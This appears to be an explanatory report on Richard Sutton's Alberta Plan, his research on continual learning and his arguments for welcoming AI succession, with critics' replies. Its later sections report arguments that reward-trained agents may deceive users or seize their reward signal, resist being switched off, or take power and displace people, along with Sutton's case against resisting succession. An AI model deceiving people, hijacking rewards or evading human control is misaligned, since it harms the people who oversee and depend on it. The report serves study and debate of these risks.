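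Steps one and two cover ordinary supervised learning that never stops, first with features the designer supplies and then with features the network has to find. (A feature is anything about the situation that the network picks out.) Steps three and four move to predicting rewards and choosing actions. Steps five to seven repeat this for tasks with no natural end, where the agent tries to raise its average reward, and add planning. Steps eight and nine combine these pieces into a first prototype that learns a model of its world and decides what to plan about. Steps ten and eleven add abstractions, and step twelve uses the resulting agent to extend the abilities of another agent, such as a person. The order is only a guide, and the three planned from the start to depart from it often.

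Step two is what Sutton now calls continual deep learning. He told Sequoia Capital that it may be the most important step "because it unlocks everything else". The policy, the value function and the model are all learned networks, and what each should learn keeps changing. The old predictions of reward become wrong when the policy improves, and the model becomes wrong when the agent enters a new part of the world. The later steps won't work unless the networks can keep up with these changes.

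### Networks that stop being able to learn

Sutton's group has shown that standard deep learning fails at continual learning. For *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, trained networks on one task after another and measured how well they learned each new one. The networks became worse and worse at learning anything new. This problem, called loss of plasticity, is separate from catastrophic forgetting.

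For the main test they used ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs in a thousand categories. Each task was to tell a new pair of categories apart after training on 1,200 images. The thousand categories allow almost half a million pairs, so the tasks never ran out. Later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a healthy learner should have done about as well on the two-thousandth as on the first. In an early version of the work, which Sutton presented in 2022, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 78%, about what a simple linear model achieves. Tuning the training settings could postpone the decline but not prevent it.

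They found the same problem in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk while the friction between its feet and the ground changed every so often. A standard algorithm learned well at first, then adapted worse and worse.

This happens because a network gradually loses the variety of behavior it starts with. Before training, developers set its weights at random, so its units (the artificial neurons) behave in many different ways that training can build on. After many tasks, some units output zero whatever the input, others duplicate one another, and the weights have grown so large that training changes them only slowly.

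Continual backpropagation, the group's remedy, keeps putting variety back. It changes the weights just as ordinary backpropagation does, the calculation behind gradient descent, but it also keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here h is the unit's output, the w's are the weights that carry this output to the next layer, and η, a number just below 1, makes the score change slowly. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. Every so often the algorithm resets one of the lowest-scoring units, giving it random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disturb what the network already does, and it waits a while before it can reset the same unit again. With this change, networks kept learning through thousands of tasks.

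The result is solid, but the networks were tiny by the standards of LLMs, and the decline may look different at a thousand times the size. Simpler remedies, such as steadily shrinking all the weights, also recovered a good part of the lost ability. Continual backpropagation also does little about forgetting.

For forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. In the simplest case, a linear predictor, the update is

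$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

where δ is the error, x the input to that weight and α its step size. Most systems use one α for everything or adjust it by a fixed rule. Sutton wants the network to learn each α from experience. If successive corrections keep pushing a weight in the same direction, its step size should grow, and if they keep canceling out, it should shrink. Most weights would end up with tiny step sizes, so a new example would leave them almost untouched. He published an algorithm of this kind for linear predictors in 1992, but getting it to work reliably in deep networks has taken far longer.

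Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" once step sizes and continual backpropagation work well together, and that he hopes to get there "in the next couple years". So in 2026 he did not yet consider step two done.

### OaK

Step eleven of the plan is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, and Sutton now gives whole lectures about it. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking toward the door until you reach it. The knowledge is what the agent has learned about where its options lead.

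The abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps building new abstractions in a five-step cycle. MIT CSAIL's announcement of the same lecture lists the steps: create a feature, pose the subproblem of achieving it, learn to solve that subproblem, learn a model of the solution, and plan with the model.

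A household robot, for example, might learn to recognize when a door is open. It then sets itself the subproblem of getting a door open, while still counting any ordinary reward it gains or loses on the way. By trial and error it learns an option that does this. Next it learns to predict roughly how long the option takes, where the robot ends up and how much reward it gains or loses. The robot can then plan in terms of opening doors rather than individual motor commands. It keeps the features that prove useful in planning and replaces the others, and it can build new options on earlier ones.

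This explains why Sutton is dismissive of much current work on world models. 胡 reports that Sutton called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator. His example of a question that a real model should let you answer is whether you would be happy if you took a certain job. Simulating atoms or pixels won't answer that question, but reasoning through a chain of large, abstract steps might.

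The difficulty is choosing the subproblems. A robot could notice millions of features, and most would make worthless goals. In the Yicai interview, Sutton bases his suggestion on watching babies, who play with a toy until they stop learning from it and then move on. An agent that could measure its own learning progress might treat that progress as a kind of reward. The idea is attractive, but it still leaves open how to measure progress reliably and how to keep the agent from spending its time on things that are learnable but useless.

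Sutton said in Shanghai that the architecture is coherent in theory but that nobody can build it yet. He told Sequoia Capital that he had "a vision and inklings" of how to do all the steps. There doesn't seem to be an official assessment of progress, but a rough one is possible. Step one has workable algorithms, at least for linear predictors. Step two has continual backpropagation, which is about half of what it needs. Steps three and four have gained from work by Rupam Mahmood, another Alberta researcher, whose agents learn from each experience once, as it happens, without storing and replaying it. Amii's *Rupam Mahmood, Streaming Deep RL, Upper Bound 2025* (2025) describes this as the end of a long-standing "stream barrier". Researchers have tried out options, planning and learned models in small settings for decades. The complete prototypes of steps eight to twelve don't exist. For the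 25% forecast to come true by this route, Sutton and his colleagues would have to do most of the plan in about four years, after spending the first four mainly on its beginning.

### Keen, Openmind and Oak Lab

Sutton has pursued the Alberta Plan through three organizations besides his university. In May 2023 he announced one of them, Openmind, a nonprofit for carrying out the plan, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023). Openmind gives away all its research, and one of its projects is a "robot kindergarten" with a company in Beijing. Ordinary robots break when they learn by trial and error, so the partners are developing robots that can withstand months of it.

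On 25 September 2023 Sutton partnered with John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, whose company Keen Technologies had raised $20 million the year before. Taproot's headline describes them as creating AGI by 2030. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) gives the more modest goal of "a genuine AI prototype by 2030" that would show "signs of life". Such a prototype could fall well short of a human mind, so meeting or missing that target would not settle Sutton's own forecast.

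The work Keen has shown publicly is a long way from either. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot that plays a real Atari console, watching the screen through a camera and moving a joystick. Programs mastered simulated Atari games years ago, but a simulator pauses while the program computes its next move. A real console keeps running, and the physical joystick and camera add delays and errors. The experiment is a good way to find out what fails when reinforcement learning is used outside a simulator, and Carmack presented it that way.

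Sutton left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. In the announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Sutton praised Carmack but said current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". Both companies believe in reinforcement learning from experience, but they disagreed about how much of deep learning to rebuild.

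Unlike Openmind, Oak Lab is a business. Sutton told Yicai that the two complement each other because frontier research needs more money than a nonprofit can raise. He also said the company will have to protect some of its ideas with patents for a while. This conflicts a little with his case for open research, though he says no technical secret lasts. At the time of the interview, he was still raising money and had not closed a deal.

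Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Javed admits this is impossible with current technology. He told Sequoia Capital that just keeping a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects cheaper and more efficient computing to make such an agent possible in five to ten years, given the right algorithms.

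Sutton supported him with a calculation, saying that five to ten years of Moore's law brings a gain of two orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years but only about 10-fold in five. The agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach the goal in ten years, or on 200 watts to reach it in five. The calculation also assumes that energy use per operation falls as fast as Sutton's rule says computing power grows, which is optimistic. Sutton told Yicai that much of the saving could come from hardware that avoids moving data between memory and processor, but Oak Lab would need someone to build such hardware at scale. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already run the agent on less than 2,000 watts. If he is right, the company could show it long before 2030.

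## Why does Sutton welcome succession by AI and reject the alarm?

Sutton uses "succession" to mean that leading power will pass from ordinary humans to enhanced humans and AIs. He thinks this is bound to happen and that people should welcome it. He has two separate reasons not to be alarmed. He predicts that people and AIs will mostly get along, provided nobody tries to control them all centrally. He also holds that if AIs did displace people, this need not be a loss, because people can regard AIs as their offspring. Evidence about how AIs behave can help test the prediction, but it can't show whether a world without people would be good.

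### From 2015 to 2026

Sutton put "The hard problem: Sharing power" last in the outline of his January 2015 slides. In a talk from the same year, quoted in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone. He then asked whether it was so bad that humans "are not the final form of intelligent life in the ...".

Sutton made a gentler case at a Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to assume human goals are best and suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so AIs with their own goals might too. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs held in an inferior position might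 eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors.

That July, in a Shanghai talk called "AI Succession", he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", as Obsolete reports. The first phrase also appears in *Robot*, a late-1990s book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Sutton was probably quoting it. Moravec wrote that the prospect did not alarm him much because he saw such machines as humanity's progeny.

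Since winning the Turing Award, Sutton has talked more about politics. In March 2025 he told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown", and that his greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. In May, *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that he described pauses in AI development, safety requirements and limits on computing power as forms of centralized control driven by fear, and compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs. In September he said the fear was "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

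He argued again against control based on "fear/safety" at UCLA in February 2026. In the abstract of that talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he wrote that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". When a Sequoia Capital interviewer asked later that year whether humans would become irrelevant, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all". He expects the world to become more interesting for humans. This answer is much more reassuring than the Shanghai talk, and he doesn't seem to have explained whether he changed his mind or was describing a different stage of the same future.

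### The four-step argument

Sutton gave Patel his case for inevitability in four steps:

1. No government or organization dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass either to AIs or to humans augmented by AI. Patel accepted all four steps.

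The opening step is true today, but the argument needs the stronger claim that countries will never agree to limit this one technology. They have sometimes agreed on narrow limits without agreeing on how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrict because there is far more to gain by cheating. Still, Sutton campaigns against restrictions, and he would have no reason to do so if nobody could impose them. Rifat also lists, among the points of agreement in Toronto, that history has unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter.

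The claim that researchers will come to understand intelligence is probably true if civilization lasts. But power could pass to machines before anyone understands them, which is a problem for Sutton's argument about value.

Step three is the strongest. The birth canal limits the size of human brains and food limits their energy, and there is no reason to think they are near the limit of possible intelligence. AIs can also copy what they have learned, while every child has to start from scratch. But whether researchers will go past human level is partly a political matter, so this step depends on the first.

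The last step fits the relation between humans and other animals better than relations among humans, where the cleverest people seldom hold the most power. Laws, money and strength in numbers also matter a lot. They might restrain an AI slightly smarter than people, but it is much less clear that they would restrain a much smarter one.

Sutton told Patel that the four things "seem clear and sure to happen". Someone who is 90% confident of each step, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at

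$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

This probability is high enough to take succession very seriously, but it leaves a one-in-three chance of avoiding it. The argument also has no timeline, and people would have far more chance to shape a transition over two centuries than one over five years.

### From inevitable to welcome

The four steps do not show that succession is good. Sutton agrees, and told Patel that bad outcomes are possible. Aging is also inevitable, yet people work hard to delay it. To argue that an inevitable succession should be welcomed, Sutton needs premises about value, and he has offered several.

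In one argument, Sutton takes the point of view of the universe and describes four great stages, which run from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings. People can make new intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how their children's minds work. The makers of a designed mind understand it and can therefore improve it. He thinks humanity should be proud of bringing about the change to designed beings.

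A later stage isn't automatically a better one, however. Sutton's pride in succession also depends on people understanding the AI they create. He complained to Patel that LLMs are "so uncontrolled, so unknown", so a world run by their descendants would not be the achievement he wants to celebrate. His own proposed agent has a similar problem, because its designers would understand its learning rules but not necessarily the abstractions it found or the subproblems it set itself.

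Another of Sutton's premises is that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them. This is a good objection, because calling a machine a child changes how people feel about it without affecting how it treats them.

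Sutton answered that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway, and that he is open to change because the world is currently "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks planned. Sutton then agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled because they were here first. He said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one particular way, and that he would rather people worked on their own local goals.

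That criticism applies at least as well to the people building superintelligence, who are choosing a future for everyone else.

Patel then suggested aiming for what good parents aim for. They don't plan a child's career, but they try to raise someone honest who refuses to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from teaching their children. Sutton accepted much of this and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

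This qualification may be the most important thing he has said on the subject, but it is hard to reconcile with his other claims. If succession has to be voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, which they can't do if it is inevitable. He could mean that each person should be free to decide whether to merge with machines or work alongside them. But someone who declines would still live in a world where others hold the power. It is also odd to tell people that "we should not resist succession" if their consent matters.

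His argument about slavery is stronger. If some AIs can suffer or have interests of their own, owning them would be a serious wrong. Rifat's account doesn't include a test for identifying them. And the argument supports giving such AIs rights, but that doesn't justify being content for them to replace people.

### Would cooperation last?

Sutton's other reason for calm is that people and AIs could cooperate. If they lived together peacefully, people wouldn't need to ask whether their own disappearance would be a tragedy. In Singapore in June 2025 he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world", according to NUS News. He blamed the dangers of AI on people and proposed changing the world AIs live in instead of the AIs themselves. He said agents won't cooperate if they grow up where cooperating isn't rational, so he wants a world where AIs find cooperation natural.

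The theory of repeated games shows what this requires. Suppose an agent gets R in each round of cooperation, T in a round when it cheats a partner who trusted it, and P in each round after cooperation has broken down, with T larger than R. If it values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, cooperating forever is worth R/(1−δ), and cheating once is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation pays when

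$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the agent needs a δ of at least 0.5 for cooperation to be worthwhile. But P is what the agent gets without its partner, and if a powerful AI could do nearly as well without people, so that P is 2.8, it would need a δ of about 0.91. If P is higher than R, cooperation isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

Step four of Sutton's argument implies that P will rise for AIs as they gain resources and power. So his argument that succession is inevitable weakens the case for peaceful cooperation afterward, unless AIs care about people for some other reason. Cooperation among humans has been helped by the fact that even powerful people get old, need sleep and depend on others.

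Sutton's partial answer, which he gave to Sequoia Capital, is that there will be many minds. His cofounder Khurram Javed argued that two of the largest systems could never fully model each other because they would be equally complex. AIs with different goals might therefore restrain one another, but they might also cooperate among themselves and leave people out. Sutton told Patel that an AI that absorbs knowledge from its copies could take in "hidden goals" that warp or destroy it, and that he expects this to become a major security problem. That danger would also give people reason to fear hidden goals in AIs.

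In Toronto the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Rifat reports that Sutton agreed. The claim may be defensible if it is about deliberate extermination. But humans have driven many species extinct by hunting them or taking their land, mostly without wanting them gone. Obsolete quotes Stephen Hawking's example of someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project.

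### Safety rules and central control

Sutton said in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He worries that central authorities would abuse their power or slow everything down. His fear is reasonable, since a body able to stop anyone anywhere from training an AI would need a great deal of surveillance.

His list of examples is too broad, however, because a rule that companies must test their products doesn't require such a body, though a worldwide limit on computing power might. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, raised this ordinary concern about product testing with the *Financial Times* in March 2025. He said that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. Sutton's exception for self-driving cars suggests he accepts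 some rules.

Sutton favors openness instead, and told 金 in July 2026 that making frontier knowledge more transparent reduces the risk of misuse. Openness lets more people find flaws and prevents one country from keeping an advance to itself, but it also helps people who intend harm. Sutton told BetaKit that he wouldn't work on military AI and that nobody should be eager to build "force-projecting AI", yet any general learning method he publishes is also available to armies.

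Some AI companies may well benefit from fear if it leads to rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. The worries also extend beyond a few interested organizations. Obsolete cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

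### The technical objection

The most direct replies to Sutton's optimism draw on reinforcement learning itself. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded to a paper by Sutton and David Silver about learning from experience. He argued that agents trained on the kinds of reward Sutton and Silver propose would by default be indifferent to people and willing to deceive them. An agent rewarded for a user's approval, for example, learns to do whatever produces approval. While the agent is weak, being helpful may work best, but once it is capable enough, it may get more reward by deceiving the user or seizing control of the reward signal.

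This also undercuts the comparison with children. 金 reports that Sutton hopes to bring up robots as individuals with potential, so that they join human society and serve it. Children are born with evolved social drives, and a good upbringing builds on them. Nobody has yet shown how to write a reward that gives a machine equivalent drives.

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of the problem and suggested that people could correct a bad reward gradually, as signs of human concern appeared. This would work for mistakes people notice in time, but an agent that gains by hiding its mistakes will make them hard to notice. Sutton doesn't seem to have published a reply to Byrnes.

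Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues for keeping control in human hands. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which start out unsure what those preferences are. He and three colleagues showed why the uncertainty helps in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Let U be the value of a plan to the human, with zero for switching the machine off. If the machine lets the human decide, it can expect

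$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

so it never does worse by leaving the off switch alone. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a human who knows the right answer is worth 6, because the human will block the plan if it is bad. The result depends on the human judging well and on the machine really wanting what the human wants, and the second condition is the one that Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to meet.

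Sutton rejects the aim of such designs. In Toronto he asked who has the authority to define the goals, and why AIs should always be servants. The question of authority is hard for Russell, because people want incompatible things. But leaving an AI's goals open doesn't avoid the choice, because whoever writes its reward has already made one.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, gave a simpler version of the worry in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has been given, and that it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This would not require malice, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. Hinton's argument is very close to Sutton's fourth step. Both men think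 highly capable agents will tend to gain power, but they disagree about whether people should expect to fare well when that happens.

Bengio spoke at the same Shanghai conference as Sutton in July 2026. The Beijing Daily article *人工智能，如何向上向善?* (2026) reports him saying that nobody yet knows how to train AI systems to be controllable and not harm people, and that the world had come through a nuclear crisis but must not lose control of large-scale AI even once. Sutton prefers to learn by trial and error, but Bengio's point is that this method fails if the world can't recover from the first serious error. The alarm grew that autumn. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Sutton does not appear to have said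 anything new about AI risk between September and December 2026.
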